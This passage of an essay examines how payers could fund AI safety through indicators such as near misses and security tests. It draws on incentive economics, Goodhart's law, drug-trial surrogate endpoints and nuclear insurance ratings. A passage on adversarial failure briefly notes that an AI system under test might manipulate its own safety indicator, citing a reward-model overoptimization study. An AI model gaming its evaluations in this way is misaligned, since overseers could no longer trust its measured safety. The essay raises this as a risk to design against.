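# Paying for AI safety when catastrophes are rare: near misses, red-team findings, security tests and capability assessments as payment bases

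## Why payment cannot wait for the catastrophe itself

Outcome-based payment means paying for a result instead of the work that goes into it. For example, a government might pay a job-training company for each trainee who finds a job, regardless of how many hours the company teaches. The government does not need to know which courses work, because the company knows this better and earns less if it chooses badly.

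Governments and private funders could pay for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. The developer, meaning the company that builds an AI system, would receive money for being safe, and how it got there would be its own affair. The payer might be a government with a tax credit or a subsidy, a foundation with a prize, an insurer with a cheaper premium, or a customer willing to pay more for a safer product. Tax proposals of this general kind already exist. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists among the market-based answers to AI risk a paper by Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel on tax policy for safety by design, and a note on AI security tax incentives from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and prefers insurance.)

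A tax credit for safety spending is the simplest of these to run, because accountants can check spending. But a developer can spend a great deal on safety and become no safer. The payer wants to avoid a catastrophe, meaning harm so large that the developer could not compensate for it, such as mass casualties or the loss of critical infrastructure.

A scheme that pays for AI safety needs a payment basis, the measured quantity that determines how much the payer pays or charges. Catastrophes themselves are too rare to work well as that basis. Paying the developer a bonus for each year without a catastrophe would reward the right outcome, but the payer would learn almost nothing from a year without one, and the developer's precautions would barely change the payment it could expect.

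### Why developers spend too little on safety

A company that paid for all the damage it did would need no reward for preventing it. But most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, which economists call an external cost. Courts can use liability to make the company pay for some of that damage, but only as much as it is able to pay.

Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no single AI company is likely to have the money to cover losses on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lawyers call a company in that position judgment-proof. A developer that could pay out $100 billion before going bankrupt would lose the same amount in either disaster, so liability gives its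 managers no reason to spend anything on reducing a pandemic-scale disaster to a Katrina-scale one.

Friedman also blames competition. A company that moves staff and computing power from new capabilities to safety may lose ground to a rival that does not. Tools for detecting and restraining dangerous AI behaviour are also easy to copy once released, so the developer that pays for the research keeps little of the benefit. Trout also points to the hope of a government bailout, which limits the loss a company expects to bear, and to the overconfidence common among founders in a young industry.

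Markets do give companies some reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally led the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier could still spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. The model covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Trout also finds that market forces already reinforce liability for small risks and for harm to a company's own customers, and sees the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. The case for outside money is therefore strongest for catastrophic harm, which is also the hardest to count.

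### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety specialists distinguish between lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator is a count of harms that have already happened, such as deaths, injuries or insurance claims. A leading indicator is a measure, available before a catastrophe, that people think changes with the catastrophe's probability, such as the share of a refinery's safety valves that fail inspection.

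Lagging indicators have the advantage that nobody disputes whether they matter, and they work well where harms are frequent. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses 2013 figures for American drivers as its benchmark, with 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so car insurers have millions of crashes to learn from and can compare groups of drivers quickly.

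A leading indicator is available earlier, but its link to the catastrophe is uncertain, and a developer may find a way to improve the number without reducing the danger. A car insurer can mostly avoid this uncertainty, but a payer worried about AI catastrophe has to accept it, because its lagging indicator would be zero for a careful industry and, most likely for many years, for a careless one too.

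### What a clean decade would show

Suppose a payer watches five developers for ten years, or 50 developer-years, and no catastrophe happens. If every developer has the same yearly risk p, and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The table gives that chance for a careful, a middling and a reckless industry, alongside the figure for a single developer.

| Yearly risk per developer | Chance that one developer has ten clean years | Chance that all five have ten clean years |
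|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |

An industry with a 1% risk is ten times as dangerous as one with a 0.1% risk, but it would still have a three-in-five chance of getting through the decade without a catastrophe. A payer who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should, after a decade without a catastrophe, put about 61% on the lower risk and 39% on the higher.

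The record is evidence against a 5% annual risk. But if the risk were 5%, the payer would most likely find out through a catastrophe, which the payments are meant to prevent. Developers also earn their bonuses individually, so the first column is the relevant one. A developer running a 5% risk every year still has a 60% chance of collecting all ten of its bonuses.

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its probability at about 3/n. The bound is the risk p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, since −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Ten years without a catastrophe at five developers is 50 developer-years, which gives a bound of 6% per developer per year (the exact figure is 5.8%). If each of the five had a 6% yearly risk, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the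 industry would be more than one in four every year, and the clean decade only just rules out anything worse. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years with five developers, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 600 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how likely a program that has run without failure for a time t₀ is to run without failure for a further time t. In their model, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance at t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. Ten years without failure, with no other evidence, therefore justify even odds of another ten.

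Even these figures overstate the evidence for safety, because they assume the 50 developer-years are independent. The five companies may use similar methods, and a catastrophe may need some condition that has not yet arisen, such as a more capable model or a determined attacker. In that case all the years without a catastrophe have a common cause, and together they amount to something closer to a single trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses the same problem for repeated runs of a program. Ruling out such pessimistic explanations by testing alone may take an infeasible number of runs. A few early failures can help by showing that the runs do not all succeed or fail together, but this is of little use when the failure is a catastrophe.

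### How large the bonus would have to be

The rarity of catastrophes also undermines the incentive. Suppose a safeguard cuts a developer's yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. The safeguard prevents $5 billion a year in expected harm (0.5% of $1 trillion), so society should want it at any price below that.

Now suppose the payer offers $100 million for each year without a catastrophe. The safeguard raises the developer's chance of keeping the bonus by half a percentage point, which is worth $500,000. A developer that looks only at the bonus will buy the safeguard only if it costs less than $500,000 a year, even though it would be well worth buying at $500 million a year.

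If a safeguard cuts the risk of a catastrophe by Δp, society gains Δp × H, where H is the harm, and the developer gains Δp × S, where S is everything the developer stands to lose if the catastrophe happens. Because Δp appears in both, the two agree on every safeguard only when S equals H. For a trillion-dollar harm, the developer must have a trillion dollars at stake. If the developer would already lose $100 billion of its own, it would need a bonus of $900 billion, paid if no catastrophe happens. At an annual risk of 1%, the payer would owe that bonus in 99 years out of 100, and would owe it to each developer separately.

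Replacing the bonus with a fine or a forfeitable deposit does not help, because neither can take more than the company owns. Holding bonuses back for ten years raises the amount at stake from $100 million to $1 billion. The safeguard is then worth $5 million a year to the developer, still a thousandth of its social value. Friedman would make the other AI companies jointly pay whatever the responsible one cannot, which raises the amount at stake from one company's wealth to the industry's. This also requires measuring risk in advance, because each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would approximate from computing power, model size and revenue. These are exposure measures, which track how much danger there is to manage but not how well anyone manages it.

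A payer who knew what the safeguard cost could offer less than the full harm. If the safeguard cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, a bonus of $4 billion for each year without a catastrophe would just cover it ($20 million divided by 0.005). If it also cut the yearly chance of some lesser warning event from 40% to 20%, a bonus of $100 million for each year without that event would do as well ($20 million divided by 0.2). The same arithmetic underlies every proposal to pay on something more frequent than the catastrophe, including proposals to hold developers liable for near misses, which are events that did little harm but could plausibly have led to a catastrophe. It holds only if the developer makes the warning event less likely by using the safeguard, and not by some cheaper trick.

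A threat to stop paying after a catastrophe works only if the payer would otherwise still be able to pay. A large enough catastrophe could bankrupt an insurer or leave a government with far more urgent claims on its money, and Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. The developer may not survive either, and managers who expect lawsuits or public anger to put their company out of business after a catastrophe have little reason to care that it would also miss next year's bonus.

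### Testing in place of waiting

A payer could run a system many times under controlled conditions and pay if it does not fail, but when failures are very rare, this testing can also take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours, so running one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

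They also tried the quicker method of repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from an earlier experiment on six programs, they estimated that testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that had to be fixed.

Nobody would ask an AI developer to limit failures to one in 10¹⁰ hours. But even a catastrophe risk of 0.1% a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, close to the 10⁻⁷ threshold Butler and Finelli set for what they call ultrareliability.

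Butler and Finelli found one case in which testing could, in theory, be quick enough. If a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each input very fast, testing takes far less time. A system that receives one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. AI catastrophes do not look much like that case, because they would probably unfold over days or months and involve people outside the laboratory. Somebody must also determine whether each result was right, as Butler and Finelli warn of software generally.

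Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula behind the rule of three to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause deaths no more often than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with the usual allowances for false positives and false negatives, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Safety becomes harder to prove as the cars improve, because the failures that provide the information become rarer.

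For less severe events, the required mileage is manageable. The zero-failure test takes 3.9 million miles, or two months, for reported injuries and 1.6 million miles for reported crashes. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes. In an outside comparison that Kalra and Paddock cite, this record suggested that the cars had fewer crashes with only property damage, but it supported no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

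Safety is also easier to measure for cars than for AI. Engineers know how many miles each car has driven, human drivers provide a benchmark, and injuries and deaths result from the same kinds of accidents. Those paying for AI safety have no agreed measure of use comparable to miles driven.

Good evidence from before the test can shorten it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a required median time to failure of a million hours and a budget for only a thousand hours of testing. The assessor can reach the required confidence only by essentially believing in the million hours before the test begins. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, makes the same point about the car figures. The post's author and colleagues had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask how much a record of safe driving adds to what a company could already claim, a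 version they consider more realistic. They found that confidence afterwards still depends heavily on confidence before.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies an old distinction in software engineering, between debug testing and acceptance testing, to language models. Debug testing looks for informative failures so that engineers can fix them. Acceptance testing estimates how reliable a system will be in use, which requires test cases that represent that use. Hard benchmarks are closer to debug testing because their tasks are curated and difficult. Passing one provides some evidence about a model's weaknesses but does not establish its failure rate.

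### New models and old records

All of these calculations assume that the system under observation stays the same, but AI developers replace their models often, sometimes several times a year. Part of a model's clean record carries over to its successor, because the company keeps its staff, its habits and much of its method, but how much is unknown. Littlewood and Strigini looked for a measure of similarity between old and new software that would let an assessor transfer the record, and reported that none existed.

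Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much can be inferred from a company's past successes, assuming its products are alike. If a method has produced n good products out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion, the expected chance that the next one is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer with ten safe models behind it, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh is not safe. They regard even this as probably optimistic, because the products are unlikely to be as similar as it assumes. For AI it is also optimistic because a year without incident does not establish that last year's model was safe.

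Repairs raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Trying to remove one fault may introduce another, and the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. Littlewood and Strigini saw only one way to gain confidence in a repair, which was to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Some faults would stay hidden through any such run. In data they cite from several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

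### Missing loss data

Insurers and regulators in older industries can use records of past disasters, but few such records exist for AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed each stage of risk management for the most advanced AI systems and found historical data sparse or absent, particularly for risks of low probability and high severity. For loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, there are no relevant historical data. Assessors can ask experts to estimate probabilities, but Ziosi and colleagues report that nobody has adequately explored the limits of this method for frontier AI. They also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty behind false precision, which is a problem when a score determines a payment.

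Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think that the gap includes more than missing data on how often harms occur. The standard insurance model calculates total losses over time from how often events occur and how much each one costs. Estimating either requires knowing what the events are. With a new drug, doctors may not know how many patients will suffer liver damage, but they know how to recognise it. Many possible AI harms have never happened or been imagined. An analyst who relies only on the record will therefore tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

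Carpenter and colleagues propose a method borrowed from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack involving a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one group would write such scenarios and a separate group of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and costs, repeating the process so that more events are considered before they happen. In their mathematical model, this gives better estimates than the historical record alone, under assumptions about what the scenarios cost to write and assess. The estimates would help a government decide how much to worry, but they would be a weaker basis for payment because they rest on the judgment of the people who wrote and assessed the scenarios, and a developer with money at stake would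 have a strong reason to dispute them.

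## What an indicator must do to carry a payment

Economists have long studied how to pay for one thing by measuring another, mostly for employees and suppliers. Their models have a principal, who pays, and an agent, whose effort the principal cannot see. For AI safety, these are the payer and the developer. In the classic model, the principal can measure the result with some random error and pays the agent a share of it. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) surveys models in which the principal cannot measure the result. Gibbons acknowledges that the classic model could not even express the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

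His examples come from large American companies. Heinz, the food company, paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, and the managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services. Sears paid mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised, and the mechanics talked customers into repairs they did not need. Payment by results works for some jobs that are narrow and easy to check. A company that installed car windscreens raised its output when it switched from salaries to a rate per windscreen, but few jobs are like that.

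Models of AI safety can also assume that safety is measurable. In Tsoy's model of a language-model supplier and its customers, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but only a regulator who can measure safety could enforce it.

### One number, several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered.

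Holmstrom and Milgrom use a building contractor to show when a fixed payment is best. The contractor divides his time between something the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on schedule, and something she cannot, such as attention to detail. Without any attention to detail, the job is worthless even if it finishes on time. The contractor will work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and does not mind how he divides them, so he will split them sensibly if the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would give him a reason to spend every hour on the schedule, so the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctuality, while contracts for commercial buildings often do because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

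A developer's safety staff are in a similar position if they already do useful work that nobody measures, such as following up an odd result. Paying for a narrow indicator could pull them away from that work. The conclusion depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If doing one makes the other easier, the best bonus is larger. For example, a security team that logs every access to satisfy an auditor can also use the logs to investigate a break-in.

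To get around the problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that the principal can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people and pay only those doing the measurable tasks by results, or can make the competing activity less rewarding. For example, a payer who cannot measure caution may still be able to reduce the reward for haste.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that a contract based on something other than the principal's own objective will generally fall short of the ideal, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by their distortion, the extent to which they reward the wrong actions, and their risk, the extent to which they vary for reasons outside the agent's control.

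### A model of gaming

A small model of this kind shows how much distortion matters. The developer chooses an amount of safety effort, a, and an amount of gaming, g, which is effort that improves the indicator without reducing the risk. The indicator equals a + k·g, where k is the effect of a unit of gaming relative to a unit of safety effort. At k = 0 gaming doesn't affect the indicator, and at k = 3 it moves the indicator three times as far as safety effort does. The two kinds of effort cost the developer a²/2 and g²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The payer pays b for every point on the indicator. Each unit of safety effort is worth V to society, where V is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would cause.

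The developer maximises

b(a + k·g) − a²/2 − g²/2.

At safety effort a, one more unit costs the developer a and earns b, so the developer stops at a = b. At gaming level g, one more unit costs g and earns k·b, so the developer stops at g = k·b. The payer therefore gets k units of gaming for each unit of safety effort, whatever the rate b.

The payment moves money from the payer to the developer and cancels out of the total. Society gains the value of the safety effort minus the cost of both kinds of effort:

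V·a − a²/2 − g²/2 = V·b − (1 + k²)·b²/2.

This is largest where a slightly higher rate would add nothing, so V − (1 + k²)·b = 0, and the best rate is

b = V/(1 + k²).

The table gives the result for several values of k. The ideal, at 100%, is the net benefit when nobody can game the indicator.

| k | Best rate | Real safety effort | Gaming effort | Net benefit at the best rate | Net benefit if the payer pays the full V |
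|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | V | V | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.8V | 0.8V | 0.4V | 80% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5V | 0.5V | 0.5V | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2V | 0.2V | 0.4V | 20% | −300% |
| 3 | 0.1V | 0.1V | 0.3V | 10% | −800% |

An easily gamed indicator should carry little money, and paying for it does little good even at the best rate. A greater harm raises both the best rate and the waste, because V is larger, but it does not change the proportions. If a payer ignores gaming and pays the full V, the cost of all the effort equals the whole benefit at k = 1, and at higher k the scheme is worse than no scheme. In general, any rate more than twice the best one does more harm than paying nothing.

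The payer cannot infer k from the indicator, because at the best rate the indicator equals (1 + k²)·b, which is V for every k. The payer would see the same improvement in the first and last rows of the table, although the developer does a tenth as much for safety in the last.

A payer that is unsure about k should lean towards paying less. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A payer that assumes 1 and pays V/2 loses 150% of the ideal benefit if k is really 3, while one that assumes 3 and pays V/10 still gains 18% of it if k is really 1. The best rate here is V divided by one plus the average of k², or V/6.

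Random error in the indicator lowers the best payment rate, as gaming does. If the developer has risk aversion r and the error has variance σ², the best rate becomes V/(1 + k² + r·σ²). Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that, for a suitable cost of manipulation, gaming weakens the best incentive by exactly as much as error does. Gibbons expects risk aversion to matter less for firms than for individuals, which makes gaming the larger worry with a wealthy developer.

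The model makes the generous assumption that gaming the indicator takes nothing away from real safety work, a simplification that Gibbons also adopts and flags. If instead the same people do both, and an hour of either takes the same effort, the developer will put every hour into whichever moves the indicator further. When k is above 1, the developer will spend every hour on gaming, so the best rate is zero.

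### Why a past correlation can fail

A payer will probably choose an indicator because it has tracked danger in the past, but that was when nobody earned anything by improving it.

Suppose a cautious developer would do two units of safety effort without any payment, and a crafty one would do one. Neither has a reason to game the indicator, so their scores are 2 and 1, which match their actual safety. The payer then offers 1 per point. The cautious developer is bad at gaming the indicator (k = 0.5) and the crafty one is good at it (k = 2). Each adds one unit of safety effort, for totals of 3 and 2. Gaming adds 0.25 points to the cautious developer's score and 4 to the crafty developer's, which raises the scores to 3.25 and 6. Both developers are safer than before, but the less safe one collects nearly twice as much money.

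This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea to a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Keith Hoskin reworded it, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the version people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

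David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided such failures into four kinds, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. Regressional failure happens because the indicator is imperfect, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes it as the easiest kind to beat because ordinary Bayesian statistics can correct for it. If luck accounts for half the variation in a safety score, and both luck and safety follow a bell curve, a developer who scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points safer than average, so the payer can halve the premium.

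Extremal failure, which is harder to foresee, occurs when effort pushes the indicator into a range where its old relationship to safety no longer holds. A developer that cuts its repair time for security holes from ninety days to thirty is probably safer, but one that cuts it to thirty minutes may be installing untested repairs.

In causal failure, the indicator and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training language models against a program that scores their answers, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the scoring program may learn to favour length, and the language model will then produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful developers may publish long safety reports, but paying by the page would lengthen the reports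 without making developers more careful.

Adversarial failure is deliberate manipulation of the indicator. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. With AI, the company might manipulate the indicator, and so might the system being tested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover manipulation by the system because its models were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

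How badly an indicator fails also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law is weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but much more common than enormous successes, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A loophole that occasionally gives a mediocre developer a near-perfect score is such an error. A prize for the highest score would be the worst way to pay on such an indicator.

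A payer could cap the payment so that a freak score earns no more than a good one, but a cap also distorts incentives. Gibbons notes that a bonus for passing a threshold gives the agent no reason for further effort after passing it, and cites studies of companies whose bonus plans with ceilings, floors and quotas had similar effects.

The payer could also keep the formula secret. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) modelled a payer who does not disclose how much each of two tasks will count, and an agent who alone knows which task is easier for it. The agent hedges by dividing its effort more evenly between the tasks. But the agent also bears more risk for the same total effort, so the payer would have to pay it more to take part.

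### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced the same choice between a slow outcome and a quick indicator. A drug trial with deaths or strokes as its outcome may need many patients and many years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure instead.

The best-known failure concerns heart rhythm. People who have had a heart attack and have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo. In 1989 they stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755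 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had improved the indicator in these patients but more than doubled their death rate. The usual explanation is that the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms.

In the same year the statistician Ross Prentice published conditions under which a surrogate can stand in for the true outcome. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The surrogate must also account for the whole effect of the treatment, so that among patients with the same reading, those who took the drug fare no differently from those who did not. The CAST drugs failed this last condition, since a patient whose heartbeat was regular because of a drug was in more danger than one whose heartbeat was regular without it.

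When a payer attaches money to an indicator, the payment plays the role that the drug plays in a trial with a surrogate endpoint. Among developers with the same score, the chance of catastrophe should not depend on whether anyone paid them for the score. The crafty developer fails this condition, because 6 points represent less safety after the payments began than they would have before. The CAST investigators could detect this kind of failure in a surrogate because 89 patients died. A payer for AI safety hopes never to have such data, so it has to argue from the mechanism and from lesser harms. An indicator that has been reliable for one safety method may also fail for another, just as a surrogate can be reliable for one drug and misleading for the next.

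The heart drugs did harm, whereas gaming in the model above is only wasteful. The general formula in Gibbons's survey also covers harmful gaming. If each unit of gaming does harm worth h, the best rate falls to (V − h·k)/(1 + k²). At k = 1, the best rate falls from V/2 to V/4 if a unit of gaming does half as much harm as a unit of safety effort does good, and to zero if it does as much harm as the effort does good. A developer that lowers its incident count by discouraging staff from reporting is gaming in this harmful way, because its engineers lose the warnings.

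### Five tests for an indicator

The models and the medical evidence suggest five questions to ask of any indicator before attaching money to it.

1. Does improving it make a catastrophe less likely? A payer should be able to describe the steps between the two. Closing a hole through which a thief could copy a model removes one route to catastrophe, whereas writing a longer report about the hole does not. The causal link must also be to the right kind of harm. The drilling company Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year in which an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people.

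2. Are there enough events to measure? If a developer has 100 events a year on average and halves the rate, the change will stand out clearly, because chance alone moves a count of 100 by only about 10. If it has one a year, it will see none at all in 37% of years, and halving the rate raises that only to 61%. Unfortunately, the more common an event is, the further it tends to be from a catastrophe, so an indicator that does well here may do badly on the causal link.

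3. What does it cost to fake an improvement, compared with making a real one? In the model, the best rate as a share of V equals the cost of gaming divided by the combined cost of gaming and real improvement, where each cost is that of moving the indicator by the same amount. If $1 million of gaming achieves what would take $9 million of real work, the share is one tenth. A payer could estimate this by hiring specialists to raise a score by any means except making the system safer, and seeing what they charge. Splitting the payment across several indicators may raise the cost of gaming, if no single trick improves them all.

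4. Who produces the number? The Heinz managers controlled the shipment dates and the Greenville teacher had the answers. Gaming is cheap for a developer that runs its own tests, chooses which results to publish or selects and pays the assessor. An independent expert's judgment is harder to anticipate than a formula. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for paying by the piece, still based about half of each worker's pay on a supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Gibbons warns that a court cannot enforce such an arrangement, so it lasts only while both sides value the relationship more than what they could gain by breaking it.

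5. Can anyone ever check it against outcomes? Companies do suffer break-ins, so a payer can eventually compare developers' scores on a security test with the intrusions they went on to suffer. For an indicator of whether people could lose control of an AI system there may be nothing to compare. Developers may also get better at gaming as the payments continue. Without outcomes to check against, the payer could see the indicator rise every year and have no way to tell how much of the rise was real.

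## How insurers and companies have paid on indicators of rare disasters

American nuclear operators have for decades paid for insurance according to how safely they seem to run their plants, although reactor disasters have hardly ever happened. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, has covered operators for harm to the public since 1958. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to hold as much of this insurance as private companies will sell on reasonable terms, and all commercial operators buy it from ANI. Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which the law would require a few large developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together.

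Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) describe the nuclear system in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. ANI supplied much of the report's material on insurance, so the account is partly the insurer's own.

American Nuclear Insurers pays first after a nuclear accident. Its limit was $450 million per site in 2020, and its *Insurance* page now lists $500 million. If the damage exceeded the limit, every US reactor owner would have to contribute up to $137.6 million per reactor at 2020 rates, or about $12.9 billion in total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since put this shared fund at about $15 billion.

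Every reactor pays the same amount into the shared nuclear fund, and ANI bills a flat fee for administering it, which was $30,000 per reactor in 2019. An operator's safety record therefore changes what it pays for the first $450 million of cover, but not its share of the cost of a catastrophe. Friedman's plan would similarly make AI companies responsible for one another's disasters, but would charge riskier companies more.

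### How ANI sets a premium

ANI has no loss record like the car insurers', and Arceneaux and colleagues say its rates depend mainly on underwriters' judgment. In *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*, ANI staff call their process "primarily qualitative".

The underwriters consider the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually affect the premium most. They measure exposure, since an accident at a large reactor near a city would do more damage however well the owner ran the plant. Only the operating history reflects how well people manage the plant. It covers radioactive releases, performance under regulation and abnormal events, and ANI compares each reactor with all the others it insures.

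According to the NRC, premiums for full cover in 1998 ranged from $190,500 for a single reactor in a rural area to $722,500 for the largest-rated reactor at an urban site with several units. This nearly fourfold difference could not have come from operating history alone, because ANI's multiplier for that history varies only from 0.8 to 1.3.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) also sends its own engineers to inspect the plants. According to its *Engineering for Safety* page, these inspections supply information for rating and supplement those of the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants and the cost of replacement power, and has used INPO's confidential ratings in setting its premiums.

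### The Engineering Rating Factor

ANI introduced the multiplier for operating history, the Engineering Rating Factor, in 1981. It combines twelve sub-factors into a score for each year and then takes a weighted average of the scores from three years. The latest year counts for 50%, the year before for 33% and the year before that for 17%. A plant with a factor of 0.8 pays 20% less than the standard premium, and one with a factor of 1.3 pays 30% more.

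The factor is premium-neutral, meaning that the surcharges fund the discounts and ANI's total income stays the same. ANI therefore has to rank the plants but doesn't need to know how dangerous the industry is. A plant's surcharge depends on how it compares with the others rather than on how dangerous it is, so if every plant improved by the same amount, no premium would fall. With dozens of plants, no single operator can shift the average much. A premium-neutral scheme for five AI developers would be more fragile, because each would make up a fifth of the average and could gain as much from a rival's bad year as from its own good one.

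The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $725,000 in 2004. The best plant would have paid $580,000 and the worst $942,500, a difference of $362,500 a year. If an average plant had one very bad year, scoring 1.3, and then returned to 1.0, it would pay an extra $108,750 in the first year, about $72,000 in the second and about $37,000 in the third, or $217,500 in all.

Even these sums overstate the cost, because ANI returns much of the premium. It holds about 75% in a reserve for claims for ten years, then refunds part of what the industry's claims have not used. In 2014 it refunded 58.6% of total 2004 premiums. If each operator's refund was proportional to its premium, the gap between best and worst shrank to about $150,000, although ANI's members kept the interest earned over the decade.

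The refund is a payment on a lagging indicator. Operators got back 92% of the reserve for 2008 but 21.5% for 1989. The refund is calculated across the whole industry, so an operator that avoids a claim shares the saving with all the others.

For a utility, the gap of $362,500 is small. The terms of NEIL's policies in 1981 imply a payment of about $2 million for each full week of replacement power during a very long outage, so the difference between the best and worst ratings was less than two days of such payments at 1981 prices. An operator had much stronger financial reasons to keep its reactor running than to improve its factor. Judging by the gaming model, such low stakes have the advantage that hardly any operator would go to much trouble to manipulate the score. If the factor improved safety, it probably did so more through the inspections and the attention managers gave to a bad score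 than through the money.

### What the insurer stood to lose

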